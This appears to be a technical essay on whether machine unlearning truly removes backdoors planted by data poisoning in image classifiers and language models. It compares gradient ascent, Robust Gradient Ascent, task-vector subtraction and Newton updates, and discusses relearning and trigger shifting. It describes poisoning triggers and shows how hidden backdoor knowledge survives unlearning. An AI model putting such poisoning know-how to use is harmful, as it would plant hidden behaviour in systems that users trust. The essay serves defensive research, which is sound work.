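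To calculate CKA, the experimenter runs the same images through two networks. For each network, they make a table of how similar its representations of every pair of images are, and then measure how well the two tables agree. If $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ are the entries for images $i$ and $j$ in the two tables,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

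where the top multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom scales the score so that 1 is a perfect match.

Yong, Ong and Chan also measured how the average representation of a set of images shifted from the original model to each unlearned model, and compared the direction of this shift with the shift from the original to the retrained models. The cosine between the two shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

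Their experiments removed a whole class of images and did not involve a backdoor. All the models below except the original had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and at least 97% on the retained ones. SCRUB, SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-P are existing unlearning methods, and POUR-P was designed with representations in mind.

| Model | Membership-inference score | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, retained classes | Direction, forgotten class | Direction, retained classes |
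|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1% | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – |
| Retrained control | 26.3% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| SSD | 4.9% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| Amnesiac | 4.2% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| POUR-P | 10.8% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 |

In the control, two retrained models have a similarity of only 0.800 on the forgotten class, so an unlearned model shouldn't be expected to reach 1. SCRUB and Amnesiac score lower than the original model. They removed the forgotten class from the outputs but moved the representations further from those of the retrained models.

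On the retained images, SCRUB and SSD moved the average representation partly in the opposite direction from retraining. This result calls for some caution because even the control reaches only 0.543 on these images, so retraining evidently doesn't move them in a very consistent direction.

*Erased, but Not Gone* treats a lower membership-inference score as stronger forgetting, but a score can also fall below the retrained control's. SCRUB covered 0.75 of the distance from the original model's score to the control's, so it undershot. Amnesiac covered 1.40 of that distance, which is an overshoot unless other retrained models score far below the control.

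A similar test for backdoors would compare representations of patched images. A retrained network should represent a patched image of a frog much like other images of frogs. If an unlearned network classifies the patched image as a frog but represents it much as the backdoored network did, the part of the network that responds to the patch may remain.

### Slightly altered samples

An unlearned model can also match retrained ones on the exact samples in the forget set but differ from them on slightly altered versions. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, use the term "residual knowledge" for cases where an unlearned model still recognises an altered forget sample and a retrained model doesn't. On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 0.03, too small for a person to notice, they found residual knowledge in more than 7% of the forget samples.

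They also argue that some disagreement is inevitable, even for methods with a proven guarantee. Their first proposition concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to change a model's answer. A guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limits how far the odds of any outcome can differ between unlearned and retrained models, roughly to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. For adversarial examples built against particular models, the factor can reach $e^{2\varepsilon}$ or more, with probability

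$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

Their second proposition gives a lower bound, slightly below the same quantity, on the chance that the two models disagree on a given input or one very close to it.

The theory is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the probability above is only about 0.02%. The second proposition also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. The experimental figure is more persuasive, but it needs a baseline, because two retrained models will also disagree on some altered images. Only the disagreement beyond that baseline is due to unlearning.

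For poisoned samples, a useful test is whether a slightly altered trigger still produces "airplane", because *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that other patterns could activate the same backdoor. An experimenter could move the patch by a pixel, change its brightness, or search for the small alteration that raises the ASR most. They would have to run the same search on the retrained models, because a thorough search can push almost any image classifier towards a chosen class.

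### Relearning

In a relearning test, the experimenter trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether it relearns the forgotten material. If it does so faster than a retrained model can learn the same material, unlearning probably left some of it in the model.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) removed individual examples from image classifiers by unlearning, then trained the classifiers further on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten examples. Accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100% with a wide variety of unlearning methods, while a model retrained without the forget set stayed at 50%.

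This is strong evidence because the extra training couldn't have taught the forgotten examples directly, and because the retrained model received the same training. Before the extra training, both kinds of model had about 50% accuracy, so the unlearned ones would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. It is uncertain whether a backdoor would return in the same way. Further training on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor, as it did for the language-switching model that Souly and colleagues tested, so the extra training could both help restore the backdoor and weaken it.

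Other relearning tests use some of the forgotten data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan fine-tuned their models on a small part of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy on new images of that class reached 90%. They report that the mismatches in representation made recovery faster.

If an unlearned model recovers a forgotten class after being given examples of it, the recovery alone proves little, since any model can learn a class from examples. Giving a retrained model the same examples shows how much of the recovery is new learning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues more broadly that current tests don't settle whether a language model has really forgotten.

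In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) compare how quickly unlearned and retrained image-generation models learn the removed data. Their unlearning method trains on the retain set while keeping its gradient at right angles to the forget set's gradient. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model took longer to relearn the removed class than a retrained model took to learn it. On celebrity photographs, where they removed groups such as male faces, the unlearned model was faster, and they conclude that it still contained information about the forgotten data.

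They take the slow relearning on digits as a sign of success, which it is if the aim is only to stop the model from producing a certain digit. But if the unlearned model learns the digit more slowly than a retrained model does, it has overshot the retrained model on this measure, and someone who knows how fast retrained models learn could tell the two apart.

An experimenter could train the unlearned and retrained models on the same small sets of poisoned images, say 10, 50 and 200, and plot the attack success rate (ASR) after each. The unlearned model still has part of the backdoor if its ASR rises after fewer images than the retrained models' ASR. If its ASR rises only after more images, unlearning has made the model resistant to the trigger. The owner may like that resistance, but retraining would not have produced it.

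### Anthropic's study of 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) is the largest recent check of unlearned language models, and it covers the models' internals as well as their answers. They reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, on publicly available models.

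Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) covers 23 models to which other people had already applied unlearning to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models' scores on WMDP-cyber, a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, had fallen towards chance, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each possible answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

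Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which unlearning disrupted a model's answers. In the models with the best scores on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stayed weakly active on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor triggered by the text's subject. Models unlearned by gradient ascent and some related methods seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. In these models, the damage also spread to text on other subjects.

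In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 and that the recovery was partial. It adds that the study doesn't show that complete removal is impossible.

Shone and Dunlap compared the knowledge left after unlearning with the original models' knowledge, which shows that some survived but not how much a retrained model would have had. A model trained without the deleted texts could still learn many of the answers from related material, in which case a test score near chance is lower than retraining would have produced. The unlearned model could then have overshot on its test score even though unlearning removed too little of the knowledge stored inside it. Checking this would require training a model from scratch without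 those texts.

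## Why does gradient ascent on poisoned samples go too far?

Gradient ascent changes the network's parameters to increase the loss, whereas ordinary training reduces it. At each step, the owner computes the gradient of the loss on the poisoned samples and moves the parameters a little way up it, so the network gets worse at producing the false labels. The method takes little compute, and Chapagain and colleagues describe it as widely used against backdoors. But it makes no use of the retrained model, so it doesn't specify how high the loss should rise before the owner stops.

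### The missing target

The loss on each poisoned sample should rise only to the value it would have after retraining, but the owner can't know that value without retraining. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) discuss this as the missing-targets problem in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. They add that different samples seem to unlearn at different rates, so each one would need its own stopping value.

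Poisoned samples can have very different target losses. In the CIFAR-10 case, the experimenters picked the 5,000 poisoned images at random, so about 500 were already airplanes and their "airplane" label is correct. A retrained model might give that label a probability of 99% on one of these images, for a target loss of 0.01. On a patched frog, it might give "airplane" a probability of 1%, for a target loss of 4.6. Gradient ascent on the whole forget set raises the loss on both, and for the real airplanes almost any increase is an overshoot.

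A target for the attack success rate (ASR) can be just as hard to guess. In one attack that Chapagain and colleagues tested on text classifiers, the attacker rewrites each text to open with a subordinate clause, and that sentence structure is the trigger. On a hate-speech dataset, a BERT model (a small language model) retrained without the poison classified only 74.8% of the rewritten texts correctly, compared with 95.0% when the trigger was a rare word. The two unlearned models listed for this case came within half a percentage point of the 74.8%, yet both gave the attacker's label to more than 45% of the rewritten texts from the other class. The retrained model probably does something similar, because the rewriting itself makes the texts hard to classify. An owner who pushed the ASR to zero would overshoot by a wide margin.

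### Ascent speeds up as it goes

In the earlier one-parameter example, $w$ sets how strongly the patch pushes the answer towards "airplane". The poisoned model is at $w=0.2$ and the retrained one at $w=0$. The poison loss is $10(w-1)^2$, with gradient $20(w-1)$. With a learning rate of 0.005, each ascent step gives

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+0.005\times 20(w-1)=1.1w-0.1$$

| Step | $w$ | Poison loss | Retain loss | Share covered, $s$ |
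|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 6.40 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 7.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 9.37 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −0.065 | 11.34 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| 4 | −0.171 | 13.72 | 1.17 | 1.86 |

The model passes the retrained one between the second and third steps and keeps going. Each step is 10% longer than the one before, because the poison loss gets steeper as $w$ moves away from 1. A smaller learning rate would let the owner stop closer to zero, but they would still have to know when to stop. In this example, the retain loss starts to rise at about the right time to stop. In a real network, few retained images contain the patch, so the rise would be much harder to see.

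Classifiers usually use a different loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the labelled class. With this loss, the step size changes far more during ascent. If $m$ is the margin for "airplane", the slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-p)$, so an ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the margin by $\eta(1-p)$. The step is tiny while the backdoor is strong and $p$ is close to 1, and it grows toward its maximum of $\eta$ as the backdoor disappears and $p$ approaches 0.

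Suppose, as in the earlier invented table, that the original model's margin is 6.0 and the retrained model's is −4.6. If ascent could act on the margin directly with a learning rate of 1, it would need about 410 steps to bring the margin to zero, where the model gives "airplane" a probability of 50%, and only about six more to reach the retrained model's margin. Nine or ten steps later, the probability of "airplane" would be about one in a million. Ordinary training takes smaller steps as it gets closer to fitting a sample, but ascent is still taking nearly full-size steps when it reaches the retrained model's margin.

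### What happened on CIFAR-10

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also found that most unlearning runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. They trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and unlearned several forget sets, using either gradient ascent alone or ascent followed by descent on the retain set in each epoch. They tried many learning rates and durations, and scored each combination with KLoM, which compares the margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models.

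The results varied with the forget set. The hardest set contained images that stand out in the first principal component, or main pattern of variation, of a matrix measuring how strongly training images influence the network's predictions. No run showed any sign of unlearning these images. With randomly chosen images, some ascent runs came closer to the retrained models on the forget set but badly damaged the network elsewhere. On a set from the second principal component, some runs with both ascent and descent improved the forget-set score without breaking the model. They took about a quarter as long as retraining to remove 100 images, or 0.2% of the data.

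With only ten random images to forget, some runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to succeed, which Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call an illusion. The average KLoM depended on the learning rate and on when they stopped the ascent, and they could recognise a good run only by comparing it with retrained models, which a model's owner doesn't have.

None of these forget sets contained a backdoor. Gradient ascent on poisoned samples also has no stopping point, because the procedure is the same. But it may break the model more or less often, since a patch gives the network a simple feature that separates the forget set from everything else.

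### Adding the retain set

Owners often combine ascent on the poisoned samples with descent on the retained ones, in the hope that the retained data will hold the model in place. Chapagain and colleagues write the combined objective as the average loss on the clean samples minus the average loss on the poisoned ones:

$$\min_\theta\; L_R(\theta)-L_F(\theta)$$

In the one-parameter example, this becomes $40w^2-10(w-1)^2$. Its slope is $60w+20$, which is zero at $w=-1/3$. With a learning rate of 0.005, $w$ goes from 0.2 to 0.04, −0.072 and −0.150, and gradually converges to −1/3. This is well beyond the retrained model, with $s=2.67$. The retain loss there is 4.44, nearly three times the backdoored model's.

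The overshoot in this case comes from the combined objective, not from stopping too late. Retraining minimised the retain loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero at the retrained model. The gradient of the poison loss is usually not zero there, so the combined objective still has a slope, and unlearning that started at the retrained model would move away from it.

Giving the poison loss a smaller weight reduces the problem. With weight $\lambda$, the minimum in the example is at

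$$w=-\frac{\lambda}{4-\lambda}$$

which is about −0.026 for $\lambda=0.1$ and −3 for $\lambda=3$. From $\lambda=4$ upwards there is no minimum at all. Only $\lambda=0$ puts it at the retrained model, and the method is then ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Taking averages also gives the poison more weight than it had in training. With 45,000 retained images and 5,000 poisoned ones, each poisoned image counts nine times as much as a retained one.

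The problem is worse for real classifiers than in the example, because $-\ln p$ has no upper limit. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the retain term cannot fall below zero, while the poison loss can grow without bound. A backdoored network has already learned to treat patched images separately from the rest, so it can keep lowering the objective by making "airplane" ever less likely on them.

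### When the forgotten and retained data share features

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that ascent fails largely because the forget and retain sets are related, so that nobody can worsen the model on one without affecting the other. Random forget sets are the simplest case. A retrained model should do about as well on randomly deleted images as on new ones, because it has trained on neither. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the forget set, they show that

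$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{F}}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|\mathcal{F}|\epsilon^2}$$

If retrained models get 93% of test images right, they should get roughly 93% of the deleted images right too. For 1,000 deleted images, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more between the two accuracies is at most about 1.3%. An owner who uses gradient ascent until the model gets most of the deleted images wrong has gone much too far.

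This argument doesn't apply directly to poisoned samples, because they carry false labels and a retrained model would predict a different label for most of them. Raising their loss is therefore right, at least at first.

The second argument concerns shared features, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues work it out for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. They use an exponential loss as a stand-in for the usual one, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that discourages large weights. Take a feature that always points to the same label. Let $d$ be the share of all training samples that have it, $r$ the share of retained samples and $f$ the share of forgotten ones. Their solutions for its weight $w$ then reduce to

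$$we^{w}=\frac{d}{\lambda}\ \text{(original)},\qquad we^{w}=\frac{r}{\lambda}\ \text{(retrained)},\qquad we^{w}=\frac{r-f}{\lambda}\ \text{(ascent and descent)}$$

Suppose the owner deletes 100 of 1,000 samples, and the feature occurs in 10% of the retained samples and 5% of the deleted ones, or 9.5% overall. With $\lambda=0.01$, the original weight is 1.713. Retraining raises it to 1.746, because the feature is more common in the retained samples. Ascent and descent lower it to 1.327, a change about twelve times as large as retraining's and in the opposite direction. This is not an overshoot, since $s$ is negative. Stopping earlier would reduce the error, but the original weight would still be closer to the retrained one.

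The same equations give a different result for a backdoor trigger, a case Mavrothalassitis and colleagues don't discuss. The patch occurs in every poisoned image and in no retained one, so $f=1$ and $r=0$. If a tenth of the training set is poisoned, the original weight on the patch is 1.746 and the retrained weight is 0. Ascent and descent correctly lower the weight, but the last equation becomes $we^w=-100$, which has no solution because $we^w$ never falls below about −0.37. The weight therefore passes zero and keeps falling. With the usual logistic loss, the penalty would eventually stop it at around −100.

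In this simple model, gradient ascent overshoots on features that only the poisoned samples have, and it can move the wrong way on features they share with retained samples. A frog image with the trigger patch and the label "airplane" has both kinds of feature, which may be why ascent can overshoot on the trigger while damaging clean accuracy.

Some of this damage can outlast further training. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example with 14 points in four places and a model that can separate them in only a few ways. The best boundary gets 13 points right. The owner then deletes two of four identical positive points. Retraining keeps the same boundary, which gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. If the owner instead combines ascent on the deleted points with descent on the retained ones, the two deleted points cancel the two identical points that should stay. Another boundary then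 has the lowest combined loss, because it gets the other ten points right, but it gets the two cancelled points wrong. Fine-tuning on the retained points afterwards may not return the model to the first boundary, because the new one is a separate local minimum of the loss.

### How the trigger moves to another class

Ascent doesn't specify which class should gain when the attacker's class loses probability. This can cause trigger shifting, a term Zhao and colleagues introduced.

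Suppose a backdoored network gives a patched frog a probability of 0.97 for "airplane", 0.02 for "truck" and 0.01 for "frog". The slopes of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. An ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the "airplane" score by $0.03\eta$ and raises the "truck" score by $0.02\eta$, but it raises the "frog" score by only $0.01\eta$.

Each step raises the probability of "truck", so its score rises faster at the next step. The difference between the scores for "truck" and "frog" grows by $\eta(p_{\text{truck}}-p_{\text{frog}})$ each time. If the owner repeats this in small steps until "airplane" is down to 1%, "frog" ends up with about 2% and "truck" with about 97%, which is as high as "airplane" was before unlearning.

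If "frog" had started with 0.02 and "truck" with 0.01, the same process would have given "frog" 97% and corrected the prediction. Ascent amplifies whichever class is in second place. It can work well on images where the network ranks the true class second, behind the backdoor's target class, and fail on others in the same forget set.

In a real network, the scores for different patched images don't move independently, because the same parameters respond to the patch in all of them. The owner is therefore changing one shared response. Zhao and colleagues argue that the remaining classes compete for the trigger, and that one class wins because the optimisation follows the steepest direction.

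Zhao and colleagues show that with only two classes, ascent on one class amounts to descent on the other, as if the owner were training the model to give every triggered text the opposite label. Both methods move the model in the same direction, but at different speeds. Training on the opposite label lowers the margin in proportion to $p$, the probability of the attacker's class, so it slows down as $p$ falls. Ascent lowers the margin in proportion to $1-p$, which makes it 99 times as fast when $p$ has fallen to 1%.

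### Robust Gradient Ascent

Zhao and colleagues designed Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA) to prevent the shift. It adds a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds. A second term preserves performance on clean data, and a third keeps the model from drifting far from a clean base model. The third term suits cases where someone has fine-tuned a public model on poisoned data, but an owner who trained the whole network on poisoned data may have no clean base model.

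*Don't Shift the Trigger* tested RGA on BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The triggers were the word "mn", fixed phrases such as "no cross, no crown", and the sentence structure described above. To check whether the trigger had shifted, which would lower accuracy on texts containing it, the researchers added it to test texts from every class, including the attacker's, and compared the unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's. The paper reports that RGA removed backdoors effectively while keeping the models useful.

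Chapagain and colleagues give detailed figures for RGA in a comparison with their own method, TICU, which trains a model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. They tested 45 combinations of five language models, three datasets and three triggers, and list only the strongest existing method for each. RGA was the strongest in 38 combinations. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the triggered answers as ones to avoid, was the strongest in the other seven, so plain gradient ascent was never the strongest.

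In 37 of RGA's 38 cases, its triggered accuracy was within about five percentage points of the retrained model's, and the median gap was under two points. These figures overstate how well RGA did, since they leave out the cases where NPO did better. The exception was Mistral 7B on news articles with the sentence-structure trigger, where RGA undershot by a large margin. Its triggered accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model, and the unlearned model still gave the attacker's label to 68.6% of triggered articles from other classes. TICU did about as badly there.

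Their results on movie reviews also show partly shifted triggers. The attacker's class is "positive", and half of the test reviews are positive, so the ASR and the triggered accuracy together determine how many triggered positive reviews the model classifies as negative. This number is calculated in the fourth column below.

| Model and trigger | Method | Negative called positive (ASR) | Positive called negative | Triggered accuracy | Retrained triggered accuracy |
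|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence structure | NPO | 6.0% | 60% | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama 2, sentence structure | TICU | 20.0% | 21% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | RGA | 3.6% | 27% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | TICU | 11.5% | 8% | 90.4% | 89.4% |

NPO had the best ASR on Llama 2, but on average it made the model call 60% of triggered positive reviews negative. A retrained model would have called at most 42% of them negative, even if all its errors fell on positive reviews. Ordinary errors can't explain NPO's skew toward negative, so in at least some runs the model had come to treat the trigger as a sign of a negative review. NPO's accuracy on triggered reviews had a standard deviation of 13.9 points over the three runs, so this effect may have been strong in some runs and almost absent in others.

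RGA shows a weaker form of the same pattern on BERT. Its 27% is above the 21% that a retrained model could reach if all its errors were on positive reviews, but runs vary enough that the difference could be due to chance. A penalty that weakens ascent limits how far the model can go past the retrained one, but it doesn't provide a target, so where the model stops depends on how quickly the penalty takes effect.

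### Subtracting the backdoor instead

The method of Abdelraheem and colleagues replaces ascent with a single subtraction. If $\theta_b$ stands for the backdoored parameters and $\theta_{b+t}$ for the parameters after more training on triggered images with the attacker's label, the difference between them is called a task vector. The method subtracts a multiple of it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_b-\alpha\,(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)$$

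In the one-parameter example, training on the poison until its loss is zero would take $w$ from 0.2 to 1, a change of 0.8. Subtracting a quarter of this change from 0.2 gives $w=0$, the retrained model. Subtracting all of it gives −0.6, an overshoot with $s=4$. The method can therefore overshoot as badly as ascent, but the overshoot can't keep growing, because the direction of the update is fixed and one number, $\alpha$, sets its length. Abdelraheem and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by trying a range of values.

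The experiments trained only the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, with 3% of the training data poisoned, and used 2,000 triggered images to compute the task vector. The triggers were a square patch at a random position, noise blended over the whole image, and a slight warp. Before unlearning, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 91% in every case. The table shows averages over four runs after the task vector was subtracted.

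| Dataset | ASR: patch | ASR: noise | ASR: warp | Clean accuracy lost: patch | Noise | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 1.25% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.8 points | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.04% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.96% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These results compare the cleaned model with the backdoored one, not with a model trained without the poison, so they can't directly show an overshoot. As a rough estimate, if a retrained model misclassified a quarter of the SUN397 images and spread its errors evenly over the 396 wrong classes, its ASR would be about 0.06%. By that standard, the zeros in the table are tiny overshoots. The patch results on SUN397 and ImageNet-1K look more like undershoots, and they varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 2.4 points. In some runs, the subtraction probably left part of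 the backdoor in place.

The loss of clean accuracy is a separate error. A model retrained without 3% of its data should classify clean images about as well as the backdoored model did, so the drop of one to four points suggests that the subtraction also moved the model in a direction that retraining would not have.

Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute the small drop to what they call weight disentanglement, in which the backdoor and the ordinary task occupy largely separate directions in the parameters, so changing one hardly affects the other. Their measurements support this for CLIP. If it holds, it also makes overshoot harder to notice, because an owner could go well past the retrained model along the backdoor's direction and see almost no change on clean images.

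Abdelraheem and colleagues cite earlier small-scale experiments in which gradient ascent and its variants did not remove backdoors well. One of their own experiments suggests why subtracting task vectors might be less prone to trigger shifting. They computed the vectors from a backdoored ImageNet-1K model and subtracted them from models trained on other datasets with the same type of trigger. The vectors remained effective on CIFAR-100, where the attacker's label was the same, and on SUN397, where it was different. A vector that works with a different label must capture some of the model's response to the trigger itself, whereas ascent acts only on the label the attacker chose.

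## When do influence-function and Newton updates go too far, and when do they stop short?

With gradient ascent or a task vector, the owner has to decide how far to move the parameters. Influence-function and Newton updates use the gradient and curvature of the loss at the poisoned model to calculate that distance. They usually take a single step, so they can't diverge as repeated ascent does, but the step can still be too long or too short.

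### Deriving the three updates

Let $L_R$ and $L_F$ be the losses on the retain set and the forget set, each added up over its samples. Training minimises $L_R+L_F$, so at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L_R(\hat\theta)=-g,\qquad g=\nabla L_F(\hat\theta)$$

Moving along $g$ raises the loss on the poisoned samples and, at first, lowers the loss on the retained ones. All three updates start from this gradient.

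The first-order update is $\hat\theta+\tau g$, where the owner sets the rate $\tau$ by hand. It amounts to one step of gradient ascent.

To derive the influence-function update, suppose the owner gradually reduces the weight of the forget samples from 1 to 0. When the weight is $1-t$, the best parameters $\theta(t)$ satisfy

$$\nabla L_R(\theta(t))+(1-t)\,\nabla L_F(\theta(t))=0$$

Differentiating at $t=0$ gives $H\theta'(0)=g$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the full training loss. The influence-function update moves the parameters at this initial velocity until $t=1$, which gives $\hat\theta+H^{-1}g$.

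The Newton update replaces the retain loss with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at $\hat\theta$, then moves to the parabola's lowest point. If $H_R$ is the Hessian of the retain loss, the parabola's gradient is $-g+H_R(\theta-\hat\theta)$, which is zero at $\hat\theta+H_R^{-1}g$.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) study how closely influence-function and Newton updates predict the retrained parameters. They note that people rarely use Newton updates at large scale because each forget set needs a new inverse Hessian. An influence function can reuse the same inverse Hessian for every forget set.

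### Why the influence function falls short on a parabola

The full Hessian is the sum $H_R+H_F$, so the influence function divides by curvature that will disappear along with the forget set. With one parameter and parabolic losses, where $C_R$ and $C_F$ are the curvatures of the two losses, it covers

$$s=\frac{C_R}{C_R+C_F}$$

of the distance to the retrained model. This is less than 1 whenever the deleted samples contributed any curvature. The Newton update is exact here, as in the earlier one-parameter example.

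With many parameters and a convex loss, $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$ is never larger than $g^{\top}H_R^{-1}g$. The influence-function update therefore never moves further along the forget gradient than the Newton update, though the two may point in different directions.

On a one-parameter parabola, the first-order update covers a fraction $s=\tau C_R$ of the distance to the retrained model, so it overshoots if $\tau$ is above $1/C_R$ and undershoots if $\tau$ is below. With more parameters, there may be no rate $\tau$ that works for all of them. If the retain loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a rate of 0.1 overshoots in the first direction ($s=10$) and undershoots in the second ($s=0.1$).

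### What decides whether a Newton update overshoots

When the retain loss isn't a parabola, its curvature changes between the poisoned model and the retrained one. For a model with one parameter, let $C(w)$ be the retain curvature at $w$, $w_0$ the poisoned value and $w_r$ the retrained value. The slope of the retain loss is $-g$ at $w_0$ and zero at $w_r$. The change in slope equals the curvature added up along the way, so

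$$g=\int_{w_0}^{w_r}C(w)\,dw=\bar C\,(w_r-w_0)$$

where $\bar C$ is the average retain curvature on the path. Each update multiplies $g$ by a scale, so the share of the distance it covers is that scale times $\bar C$:

$$s_{\text{first-order}}=\tau\bar C,\qquad s_{\text{influence}}=\frac{\bar C}{C(w_0)+C_F(w_0)},\qquad s_{\text{Newton}}=\frac{\bar C}{C(w_0)}$$

The Newton update overshoots if the average curvature along the path is higher than the curvature at the start, as when curvature rises along the way. It stops short if the curvature falls. An influence-function update overshoots only if the average curvature of the retain loss along the path exceeds the curvature of the full loss at the start. Rubinstein and Hopkins also add up curvature along a path in their proof, but they use the Newton step as the path, to bound the update's error.

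With many parameters, the Newton step is $H_R^{-1}\bar H_R(\theta_r-\hat\theta)$, where $\theta_r$ are the retrained parameters and $\bar H_R$ is the average retain Hessian on the straight line from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta_r$, so the step can be too long in some directions and too short in others.

### A small logistic-regression case

Suppose a logistic-regression model decides between "airplane" and "frog" and has a single weight $w$, for a white patch in the corner. It assigns probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ to a patched image being an airplane. Ten retained images happen to have a white corner, and nine of them are frogs. A model retrained on these images assigns a 10% probability to a patched image being an airplane, which corresponds to $w_r=-2.20$.

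An attacker adds $k$ patched frog images labelled "airplane". After training on all the data, the model gives a patched image probability $p=(k+1)/(k+10)$ of being an "airplane". The table shows this probability before and after each update.

| Poisoned images | Before | After influence function | After Newton | $s$, influence function | $s$, Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 29% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
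| 20 | 70% | 47% | 12% | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 90% | 77% | 0.1% | 0.22 | 2.02 |

In logistic regression, each of these images contributes curvature $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when the model is confident. With 8 poisoned images, the model starts at 50%, where the retain curvature peaks at 2.5. The average along the path is only 1.82, so the Newton update stops short. With 80 poisoned images, the model starts out confident, and the retain curvature is 0.9. The average is again 1.82, about twice the starting value, so the Newton update goes about twice as far as it should.

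In this example, a strong backdoor makes the Newton update overshoot and the influence function undershoot. A second full Newton step would make the result worse, because the loss is very flat where the first step ends. It would send $w$ to about +73, and the model would classify every patched image as an airplane with probability near 1.

The correct first-order rate is between 0.51 and 0.55 in all three cases. A rate of 0.1 would cover less than a fifth of the distance to $w_r$, and a rate of 1 would cover nearly twice that distance. The owner can't calculate the correct rate without knowing $w_r$.

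### A trigger that no retained image contains

An attacker is more likely to choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary images, in which case the retained images have no effect on $w$. If training also includes a penalty on the weight, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the retrained weight is zero, and the Newton update is exact because the penalty is quadratic.

The influence function does badly here. Training on the poison stops where $k(1-p)=\lambda w$. The curvature from the poisoned samples is $kp(1-p)=\lambda pw$, so the full curvature is $\lambda(1+pw)$ and

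$$s=\frac{1}{1+pw}$$

If the poisoned weight is 6, the influence-function update lowers it to 5.14, which is 14% of the way to its retrained value. The model still gives "airplane" a probability of 99.4% on patched images, so the attack success rate would hardly change.

The Newton update has its own weakness in this case because it depends entirely on the penalty. Without a penalty, the retain curvature is zero and the update is undefined. People often add a small constant, called damping, to the Hessian to make it invertible. With damping $\mu$, the Newton update covers $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ of the distance. If the damping is a hundred times the penalty, the update leaves 99% of the trigger's weight in place.

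### Why a shared trigger makes the estimate harder

In logistic regression, the gradient on one sample is $(p-y)x$, where $x$ is the list of input features and $y$ is 1 for "airplane" and 0 for "frog". Every patched image has the same pixel values in the patch, so part of each gradient points in the same direction. These shared parts add up over the forget set, while the parts that differ from image to image partly cancel.

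Suppose the shared part of each image's gradient is a tenth as long as the rest, which points in a random direction. Adding the gradients of 5,000 images makes the shared part 5,000 times as long but the random part only about 71 times as long (the square root of 5,000), so the shared part of the total is about seven times as long as the rest. Something similar should happen in a deep network if the same neurons respond to the patch in every image.

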